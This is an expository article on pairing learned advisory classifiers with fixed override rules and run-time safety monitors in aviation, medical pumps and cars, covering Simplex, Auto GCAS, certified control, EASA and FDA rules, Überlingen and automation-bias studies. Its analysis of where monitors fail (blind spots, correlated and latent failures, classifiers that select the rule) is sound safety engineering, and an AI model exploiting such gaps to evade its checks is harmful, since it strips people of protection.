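# Fixed override rules over advisory learned classifiers in aviation, medical devices and railways

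## The design: a learned classifier that advises and a fixed rule that decides

Many safety-critical machines combine a model trained on data with a short fixed rule that people wrote and checked. The model is good at judgements that nobody knows how to write down as instructions, and the rule decides what happens when the model's output could cause harm. Designers in aviation, medical devices and railways all use this pairing for the same reason, though under standards that differ in detail. If the rule keeps the system safe whatever the model does, they need to prove less about the model itself.

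### The two parts

After surgery, a patient can press a button on a hospital pump to get more morphine. Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* cites such a pump as a device that has to be safe even though no engineer can verify the patient. A manufacturer might add a trained model that reads pulse, movement and breathing and classifies each moment as "needs more relief" or "does not". This model is an *advisory classifier*, which sorts inputs into categories and informs a person or another system but does not have final authority.

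The manufacturer also writes an *override rule*, a fixed condition and action that can veto the classifier's output, replace it or act regardless of it. Here the rule might be to withhold any dose that would bring the past hour's total above 6 milligrams. A component called the *safety monitor* evaluates the rule while the pump runs. Too much morphine suppresses breathing, so a stopped pump is the *safe state*, a condition that avoids the harm.

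A *demand* is a situation in which the system must respond correctly to avoid harm, such as a moment when one more dose would dangerously slow the patient's breathing. A classifier that recommends the dose at that moment makes a dangerous error. The rule's *coverage* is the share of those errors that it catches and corrects. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) treats coverage as a conditional probability, the chance that a checker flags a failure given that the failure has occurred. If the classifier errs dangerously on one demand in 1,000 and coverage is 99%, the system fails to prevent harm on one demand in 100,000. Coverage depends on the classifier as well as the rule, because the classifier affects which cases reach the rule. Retraining the classifier can therefore change coverage even if the rule stays the same.

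An hourly limit of 6 milligrams does not protect a frail patient who cannot tolerate 4. Such patients fall in the rule's *blind spot*, the set of dangerous situations in which it does not act even when it works as specified. If the classifier learned from records that contained few frail patients, it may well err on the same people. Engineers call it *correlated failure* when the classifier and the rule fail in the same situations more often than their separate failure rates would imply. The rule can also make a *false intervention*, which means it acts when there is no danger. For example, a patient long used to opioids could safely take 7 milligrams, but the limit blocks that dose and leaves the patient in pain.

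An *integrity level* is the rigour a standard requires of a component. These levels are called development assurance levels A to E in aviation, safety integrity levels 1 to 4 in rail, and software classes A to C in medical devices. The standards also use the term *run-time assurance*, which means using an assured monitor and an assured fallback to keep an unassured function within bounds during operation.

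### Four arrangements

The hourly limit on the pump is a veto, a rule that checks the classifier's proposals and blocks unacceptable ones. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues design a veto for a system that warns a pilot of nearby aircraft and suggests ways to avoid them. The system uses positions that other aircraft broadcast, and these can be wrong or forged. A monitor compares each broadcast position with a second sensor and requires, among other things, that the two agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude. When they disagree, a selector restricts what reaches the pilot, for instance by suppressing warnings or passing on only vertical manoeuvres. Nothing replaces the withheld advice, which is acceptable here because the pilot is flying in clear weather and can look out of the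 window.

A veto can't help when the classifier fails to raise an alarm, because there is no output to block. The rule then has to act on its own check of the situation. On the pump, a separate sensor could cut the flow whenever the patient's breathing rate fell below a threshold, whatever the classifier recommended. F-16 fighters carry a rule of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides a human pilot instead of a classifier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system continually projects the path of one standard recovery, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up, and compares that path with stored terrain data. When the path, with a margin added, meets the ground, the system flies the recovery without waiting for the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and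 the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fixed rule needs another controller to switch to. The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed to protect a system against an experimental controller, supplies a trusted fallback. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, traces the general statement of the idea to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha illustrates the idea with a sorting program. A fast, unverified sorter runs in isolation, and a small verified object lets it rearrange the list but not add, drop or alter items. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, a slow but verified sorter does the job, so the output is correct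 no matter how badly the fast sorter performs.

Control commands are harder to mark right or wrong. What a monitor can often establish is whether the fallback could still rescue the system after the command took effect. Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a car driving straight at a wall. Let *x* be the car's position, negative until it reaches the wall at zero, and *v* its speed towards the wall, with maximum braking of one unit. The requirement that the car has not yet hit the wall, *x* ≤ 0, is too weak, because a car two feet away at 100 miles per hour satisfies it. The useful condition is that the brakes can still stop the car in time:

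*v*² ≤ −2*x*

With the wall 8 metres ahead and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the limit is 4 metres per second. Before each command takes effect, the monitor computes the state that the command would produce. If that state satisfies the condition, the monitor allows the command; otherwise it applies the brakes. Braking from any state inside the permitted region leads to another state inside it, so a car that starts there never leaves. The proof holds however the complex controller behaves, but it relies on a model of the car. The guarantee no longer holds if the tyres, sensors or delays differ greatly from that model, so designers add margins.

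Sha's example of the idea in use is the Boeing 777, though neither of its controllers is a trained model. A complex controller built for the 777 normally flies the aircraft, and a secondary one uses control laws from the older 747. The complex controller should stay within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle, so it can operate only in states from which the fallback can be shown to recover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, identify this restriction as the limit on Simplex and loosen it for mobile robots by keeping several fallback controllers and choosing among them as conditions change. Their system stayed safe under injected faults and kept a controller trained by imitation within safe limits.

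Vetoes, independent readings and fallbacks all need a monitor that can recognise danger. For a pump, a breathing sensor may be enough. A car among pedestrians needs learned vision software to interpret the scene, and a monitor that relied on that software would have the same problem as the system it monitors. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires the main system to justify driving ahead with a certificate containing the proposed action and a set of laser-ranging (LiDAR) points. The sensor signs the points, so the main system can select them but cannot forge them. Each point is physical evidence of a clear line from the car to where the beam bounced back. The monitor checks only that the points lie far enough ahead and cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a given size. This check doesn't need sophisticated software, even though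 finding suitable points in falling snow may. The design still depends on trustworthy sensors and actuators.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Hobbs and colleagues class Auto GCAS as a Simplex design because its pull-up is a fallback controller, but it is useful with an unconscious pilot because it acts on its own reading.

### Why engineers split the system

Conventional assurance checks whether software meets its specification, but a learned classifier usually has no specification precise enough to check against. Jackson and colleagues observe that designers use machine learning for perception because nobody has a succinct statement of which inputs should give which outputs. Large neural networks are also hard for automated provers to handle, but a better prover would not solve the problem, because a proof needs a precise statement to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance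 of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the principle that critical components require near-complete understanding. They judge this infeasible for learned components and conclude that designers should minimise trust in them and use simpler, sometimes highly assured components to guard them.

Testing alone is not enough to show that a learned classifier is safe. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is below the human rate of about one per 100 million miles. Any change to the code, including retraining, invalidates that evidence. Commercial aviation has a stricter target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

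A short rule avoids most of these problems. Colleagues can review the pump's hourly limit in an afternoon. If the pump records the running total from 0 to 10 mg in steps of 0.1 mg and offers twenty dose sizes, the rule has 2,020 possible inputs, and a test program can try them all. Longer rules need proof, which has taken a lot of work. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. So engineers have a strong reason to keep the trusted part small.

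Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. This is right for the car and the wall, because the rule is sufficient by itself. It is less convincing for the pump, because an hourly limit catches only some dangerous errors, and a retrained classifier may make more of the errors that the limit misses.

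More recently, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) took the same view in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, urging engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They treat learned components as untrusted black boxes that need external checks at run time. They also concede that a guard over perception may have to use AI itself, because perception is difficult without it. In that case, the contrast between an opaque model and a transparent rule largely disappears, and engineers can only hope that the two opaque models differ enough not to fail together.

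### The separation argument

The reasoning behind the split comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. The classifier has no final authority. None of its outputs can cause harm unless the override rule, or a person able to refuse, lets it through.
2. The rule covers the dangerous situations.
3. Engineers have implemented the rule correctly, so that it does what its specification says, in time, on hardware that works.
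4. The classifier cannot disturb the rule or its inputs.
5. The classifier and the rule do not fail together more often than the safety analysis assumed.

Therefore developers may hold the classifier to a lower integrity level than the possible harm would otherwise require.

This conclusion matters in practice because it lets designers use functions that are too complex to certify to the highest level. Sha describes a flight guidance system, too complex to certify above Level C, that steers an autopilot certified to Level A. Torens and colleagues write that run-time assurance allows the complex function's level to be lowered, but the monitor must meet the highest level that the function called for. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, describe the same trade-off for cars.

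Premises 3 and 4 are closest to ordinary engineering. Sha asks designers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part and that the simple part runs on time. But the words "or its inputs" are easy to overlook. Jackson and colleagues point out that in a standard Simplex design, the safety controller depends on software outside it to turn raw sensor data into positions and obstacles. If that software is a trained model, even a perfectly isolated rule still acts on the model's errors.

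Premise 2 is harder to secure. Törngren and colleagues give their supervisor its own sensors and two sets of conditions for taking over, one about the health of the main system and one about the traffic around the car. Even so, a main lesson they report is that it is difficult to write conditions that cover every relevant hazard. Some gaps are deliberate. Popov and Strigini distinguish complete checkers, specified to flag every wrong output and nothing else, from partial checkers, specified to miss some failures to keep them simple. Most rules short enough to review in an afternoon are probably partial.

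If premises 2 and 3 held without exception, premise 5 would be unnecessary, because a rule with no gaps and no faults would never fail together with the classifier. In practice they always fall somewhat short, and the further they do, the more the argument depends on premise 5. Popov and Strigini suspect that engineers trust checkers because they believe that a checker, which does a different and simpler job, should make different mistakes. They warn that similar intuitions about independently written programs proved wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend safety monitors but caution in the same list that "independence of failures should not be assumed".

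### Missed dangers and false interventions

A rule can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. Suppose the pump's breathing rule stops the flow below 8 breaths a minute. Some patients at 10 are already in trouble, so the designer raises the threshold to 12. The rule now stops the flow for those patients, but also for healthy sleepers who breathe slowly. As long as patients who are safe and patients who are in danger overlap on the one quantity the rule uses, moving the threshold can only reduce one error by increasing the other.

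A rule that uses more data, or analyses it better, can reduce both errors, but it is less simple. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a conflict among three properties that a conventional monitor for self-driving cars should have. It should be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents harm across a wide range of conditions). A monitor that brakes when more than 10% of LiDAR points show something close ahead will miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer points than that. If the threshold is low enough to catch the motorcycle, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road. Software that tells snow from motorcycles would help with both problems, but it may be too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues propose certified control to avoid this conflict. The main system separates snow from obstacles and selects LiDAR points, and the monitor checks only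 those points.

The right balance between false and missed interventions depends on how much harm each causes. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which may reopen needlessly many times as long as they never close on a person. False interventions can also be dangerous. Emergency braking on a clear motorway risks a collision from behind, and Törngren and colleagues note that a car that stops in a fast lane or a tunnel is not in a safe state.

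The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would remove its protection entirely. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and recovered when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery was possible. For low flying, pilots can also select a mode with smaller margins, which gives them less protection.

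## What makes a classifier advisory

The first premise of the separation argument is that a fixed rule or a person can always stop the classifier's output. Engineers can confirm this for a fixed rule, such as the hourly limit on the pump, by inspecting the design. It is harder to confirm for a person, because a nurse may have the right to reject a recommendation but lack the time or information to do it. Regulators use different criteria for what counts as advisory. In European aviation the criterion is who makes the decision, in American medical law it is whether the professional can check the advice, and in the EU's AI Act it is what a failure would do.

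### Who decides: the aviation levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its authority relative to the person using it. EASA's March 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, sets out three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation; 1B, help in choosing decisions and actions | The user, with support from the AI | The user |
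| 2A, cooperation; 2B, collaboration | The user, or the system under the user's direction and oversight | The system can act, and the user can override it at any time |
| 3A, advanced automation with a human safeguard | The system | The system, with a person monitoring remotely |
| 3B, advanced automation without supervision | The system | The system, with no user involved |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct user and no link to a decision.

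Most classifiers that report to a person would be at Level 1. But the scale measures authority relative to a human user, not a fixed rule. If the pump's classifier released doses with nobody watching and the hourly limit capped the total, the classifier would still be advisory relative to the limit, which could veto it every time. A comparable aviation system would nevertheless be at Level 3B, because the system as a whole decides and acts without a person.

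These levels are not yet law. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They contain general specifications for systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual parts of aviation.

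EASA (2026) published the next draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, one option at that level is "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human monitor. That would bring the scheme much closer to a safety monitor with final authority.

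The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This would leave formal authority with people, but that authority may have little practical effect in a busy cockpit. EASA tells other authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

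### Whether the user can check: American medical software

In the United States, a similar question helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
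- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a recorded diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Only the last two criteria concern authority. A program that measures a nodule on a scan is a device because it reads an image, even if the radiologist has plenty of time to reject the measurement. The pump's classifier would also be a device, because it reads a continuous stream of pulse and breathing data.

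FDA (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026, describes what independent review requires. The professional should be able to find out, in plain language, what information the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and whether the patients in the data resemble their own. The output should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the current patient's record. In one example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device because its developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs or said which of them influenced the recommendation, even though the doctor has plenty of time and training.

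The FDA also does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision meets the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the advice. It cites *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead them to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no prompt came. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has not defined "time critical".

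Software that gives only one recommendation looks more like an instruction than a list of options, and it fails the FDA's criterion about supporting judgement. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) explains that the agency will now use its discretion not to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The weakness of the review criterion is that it concerns only what the software is intended to let professionals do. Some developers may need to run usability tests, but the FDA does not generally ask for evidence that professionals actually review the basis of the advice, or catch errors when they do.

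### What a failure would do: the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a *safety component* as a part of a product that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product can count as high-risk, which brings obligations on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 narrowed the category. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system now performs a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. AI used solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience, in matters unrelated to safety, no longer counts. Calling a product an assistant does not exempt it, because a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, as the law firm DLA Piper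 notes. AI that optimises a factory's energy use may fall outside the category, but AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown performs a safety function.

This is a better guide to real authority than the job title of whoever presses the button. However, the definition does not say whether to judge a classifier with its override rule in place or without it, and the answer could change the result. If the pump's classifier recommends far too much morphine and the hourly limit blocks it, the malfunction endangers nobody, but a smaller overdose that the limit lets through would still endanger the patient.

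The EU AI Act's high-risk obligations begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. In aviation, the requirements apply through EASA's own rules, which is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act.

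### Seconds to act: TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for decades, and pilots must normally obey its *resolution advisories* despite the name. TCAS uses fixed logic, with no trained model. It tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb", when it predicts a dangerously close pass within roughly 15 to 35 seconds. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, and TCAS is designed on the assumption that they begin within about five seconds.

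On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an advisory to descend to the Boeing's. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing everyone on board.

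The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, concluded in its 2004 report that the international rules and the operating instructions for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months before the collision, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified its procedures. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns of a resolution advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

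TCAS was still called "advisory" after procedures gave it clear priority. Airbus later added an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself. A learned system with the same role might appear to be Level 1 on EASA's scale if the pilot still moved the controls, even though the pilot would have very little left to decide.

Überlingen also shows that being able to refuse a system's instruction does not always protect people. TCAS had coordinated the two aircraft's manoeuvres, so when the Tupolev's crew rejected its instruction, the other crew's compliance became dangerous. Refusal helps when the person knows something the system does not and has time to use it. The Tupolev's crew had a contradictory instruction from a controller who did not know what TCAS had told them.

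### Advice that people nearly always follow

Experiments suggest that clinicians often miss a classifier's mistakes even when they have more time to catch them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade attributed to an AI system, but the experimenters had chosen the grades and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Some of the wrongly labelled images may have been harder to grade to begin with, but it is difficult to explain such a large gap that way.

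The FDA's approach assumes that professionals can judge a recommendation better when they can see its basis. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, which was not a statistically significant improvement over predictions alone. The FDA asks for much more explanation than highlighted images, but the result is still a reason not to assume that clinicians will catch an error because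 they have access to an explanation.

Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, to two groups. Both groups could consult a language model's advice on six cases. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with sound advice. The trial was small and used written cases, so it is weak evidence of how often bad advice misleads doctors on a ward.

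Other experiments found more resistance to wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of only 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. This is weaker support for the FDA's view of urgent decisions than one might expect, but these experts had formed their own opinions before they saw the AI's, and a doctor responding to an alarm often has not.

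People can also give good advice too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and that access to the predictions did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. If a faint shadow misleads both the doctor and the model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. A person can therefore fail in the same cases as the classifier, just as a fixed rule can.

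A high acceptance rate is not a bad sign by itself. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and users reject 15. Those 15 could include all 10 wrong recommendations or none of them, and the acceptance rate would be 98.5% either way. To judge whether users are a safeguard, a hospital needs to know what share of the wrong recommendations they reject, which it cannot calculate if it records only acceptance.

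### Silence, ranking and the choice of rule

A classifier is advisory only if the person it advises can see its output and reject it. Hospitals have good reason to want software that filters alarms, because staff already ignore so many. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. But if a classifier silences a true alarm, the nurse does not know there was a decision to question.

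A classifier's authority depends on what would have happened without it. If it only adds warnings to an existing set, a missed warning leaves the old protection in place, at least until staff come to rely on the new warnings and watch less closely. If it removes warnings that nurses used to receive, wrongly withholding one takes protection away immediately.

Ranking alarms can have the same effect as silencing them. If 20 alarms are waiting and a nurse can deal with six an hour, the patient ranked nineteenth waits about three hours. For someone who has stopped breathing, that is no different from having no alarm. The display may still show every alarm and the nurse may be free to take them in any order, but the ranking exists because nobody has time to examine them all. A fixed rule can limit the harm by sounding any alarm that has waited, say, two minutes, or by keeping certain alarms out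 of the ranking.

A classifier can also gain authority by choosing which rule applies. Suppose the pump's manufacturer adds a model that identifies patients who are used to opioids and raises their hourly limit from 6 milligrams to 10. Every dose must still pass the rule, but if the model mistakes an ordinary patient for a tolerant one, the rule will work as designed with the wrong limit and may allow 9 milligrams in an hour. The mobile robots of Jäger and colleagues, which select among several fallback controllers as conditions change, would have the same problem if a trained model made the selection.

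The manufacturer could let the model lower the limit but never raise it above 6. The model's mistakes could then cause unnecessary pain but could not weaken the original protection. Tolerant patients, who were the reason for adding the model, would not benefit. It is still a sensible default to let a classifier tighten a safety rule on its own but require separate evidence before it loosens one. This only works if the stricter rule is safer, which is true of a morphine limit but not of a car that might brake hard on a motorway.

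### A test of authority

Engineers can more reliably decide whether a classifier is advisory by working out what happens if its output is wrong and nobody intervenes. They go through the possible wrong outputs, including silence, a low ranking and the choice of the wrong rule. For each one, they assume that people follow the advice, or carry on as usual if no warning comes, and that fixed rules still operate, because these do not depend on anyone noticing. If harm follows, the classifier has authority in that situation, even if the manual calls it advisory.

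EASA takes a similar position on AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if someone independently checks all of its outputs. Otherwise, if safety work depends on those outputs, EASA wants the tool itself qualified, with more rigour where the risk is higher.

By this test, the classifier in the original pump is advisory for some doses but not others. When it recommends a dose that would take the total to 8 milligrams, the limit blocks it, so the classifier is advisory. When it recommends 5 milligrams for a frail patient who cannot tolerate 4, the limit doesn't block the dose and the patient gets it. The classifier has authority in that case, even though the model and its label are the same. More generally, a classifier that can trigger an action has authority wherever the override rule fails to block a harmful action, unless something else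 would block it.

Almost any useful advice would fail this test, because it could hurt someone who followed it when it was wrong. A system that fails can still be acceptable, but its safety case depends on a person, so developers need evidence of how often that person stops a wrong output in realistic conditions. That rate is in effect the person's coverage, like a rule's. If a classifier errs dangerously once in 1,000 demands and its users catch 45.5% of the errors, as the most experienced radiologists did with wrong grades, a dangerous error gets through about once in 1,800 demands. With the least experienced group's 19.8%, one gets through about once in 1,250. The fixed rule with 99% coverage let one through once in 100,000.

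## Aviation: assurance levels and run-time monitors

Aviation engineers also judge a component by the harm its failure would cause. They list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by its effect on the aircraft and its occupants. That class determines the limit on how often the failure may happen and the required development assurance level.

### From severity to assurance level

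The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, gives the limits for airliners. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has matching levels, which *DesCert* (2022) lists beside the severities. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives at each level.

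| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or an overloaded crew | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
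| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

For catastrophic failures the FAA adds a second condition: no single failure may cause one, however unlikely that failure is.

The probability limits cover faults such as relay wear, which occurs at a rate engineers can measure on a test bench. A failure rate describes design mistakes badly, because they are present from the first flight and have the same effect whenever the conditions for them arise. Aviation therefore relies on careful development to keep them out, and the assurance level determines how much care is required.

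A trained classifier behaves partly like an unreliable part, because it errs on a measurable share of its inputs, and partly like a faulty program, because it errs on the same inputs each time. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) therefore gives a learned function both an assurance level and a probability of failure. In the paper's illustrative hazard table, an erroneous pitch angle may occur no more than once in a billion approaches. According to the paper, EASA considers an estimate of this probability necessary but not sufficient.

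Moving a component from level A to level C removes only nine objectives. Much of the difference is in how thoroughly developers test the code. At level C, tests have to run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and someone other than the developer has to check more of the work. Neither kind of testing reveals much about a neural network, because its program is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions that almost any input runs in full, while its behaviour depends on the numbers learned in training.

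### Dividing a catastrophic failure between two members

A learned autopilot that could fly a cargo aircraft into a hillside would need assurance level A if it worked alone. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found no agreed way to demonstrate the assurance of learned components. They doubt that a design with no safeguard would be acceptable where safety requirements are more than minimal.

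The manufacturer adds a monitor that detects terrain and can pull the aircraft up itself. The aircraft now hits the hill only if the autopilot errs and the monitor or its pull-up also fails. The autopilot and the monitoring system form a *functional failure set*, which *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a set of FAA conference slides, defines as the member or group of members whose anomalous behaviour leads to a given failure.

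ARP4754A, a 2010 guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets independent members of the set carry different levels. The current edition, ARP4754B, keeps the general principles, but the detailed procedure is now in ARP4761A, its companion on safety assessment, as Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* points out. The aircraft's designers have these choices:

| What the designers show | Learned autopilot | Monitor and pull-up |
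|---|---|---|
| No independence | A | A |
| Independence, with the monitor carrying the main burden | C | A |
| Independence, with the autopilot carrying the main burden | A | C |
| Independence, with the burden shared equally | B | B |

Fenn and colleagues describe a simple monitor at level A with a complex function at level C as a typical arrangement for conventional software. It is also the obvious choice for a learned autopilot, because assigning level B to both components would require level B evidence about the trained model.

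Level C is a minimum, and the autopilot can stay there only if its errors can't cause something worse that the terrain monitor doesn't detect. If the autopilot could also pull up hard enough to break a wing, and the monitor didn't detect that, the autopilot would again need level A unless the designers added another safeguard, such as a load limit. A manufacturer that has already lowered the autopilot's level because of a safeguard elsewhere on the aircraft may not lower it again because of the monitor.

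The designers must still meet the probability limit. Suppose the autopilot heads for terrain once in 100,000 flight hours, and the monitor fails in one of every 10,000 such cases. If the two failures are independent, a crash occurs once in a billion hours, which just meets the limit. But if in one of every 100 cases the cause of the autopilot's failure also disables the monitor, crashes occur about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often.

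A monitor can also break without anyone noticing, because it normally does not need to intervene. The FAA calls this a latent failure and wants designers to detect it or limit how long it can last. If the autopilot fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the monitor is already broken at that moment must be no more than one in 10,000. A self-test before each flight can help meet this limit, though it will not reveal situations that the rule was never written to detect.

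### What counts as independent

The standards distinguish two kinds of independence that protect against development mistakes. *Functional independence* means that the members do different things, so one mistake in a requirement is unlikely to affect both. *Item development independence* means that the pieces of software or hardware have different designs, perhaps from separate teams using different programming languages and processors. One coding mistake or faulty compiler is then unlikely to affect both.

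A learned autopilot and a hand-written terrain rule can make the same error even though they look very different by either standard. Suppose both take the aircraft's height from one pressure altimeter, and the requirements for both assume that the crew has entered the correct local pressure. If the setting is 10 hectopascals too high, both will calculate a height roughly 270 feet too high, even if they have different programmers and processors.

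Regulators from Brazil, Canada, Europe and the United States discussed common mode errors between 2022 and 2025. Their report, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, gives the example of one function programmed twice, with different code and compilers. This protects against some programming errors but not against a mistake in the specification. Rewriting a requirement as a diagram does not make it a different requirement. The regulators prefer an alternative function that behaves differently and more simply, and uses fewer sensors.

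*Common mode analysis* must show that each claim of independence in the safety assessment is justified. Engineers review possible shared causes, from wrong requirements to manufacturing and maintenance errors, and record the possible effects of each and what would prevent it. The FAA's list of possible causes includes sensors that supply several systems. The agency also wants engineers to pay particular attention to events that could damage both a system and its safeguard.

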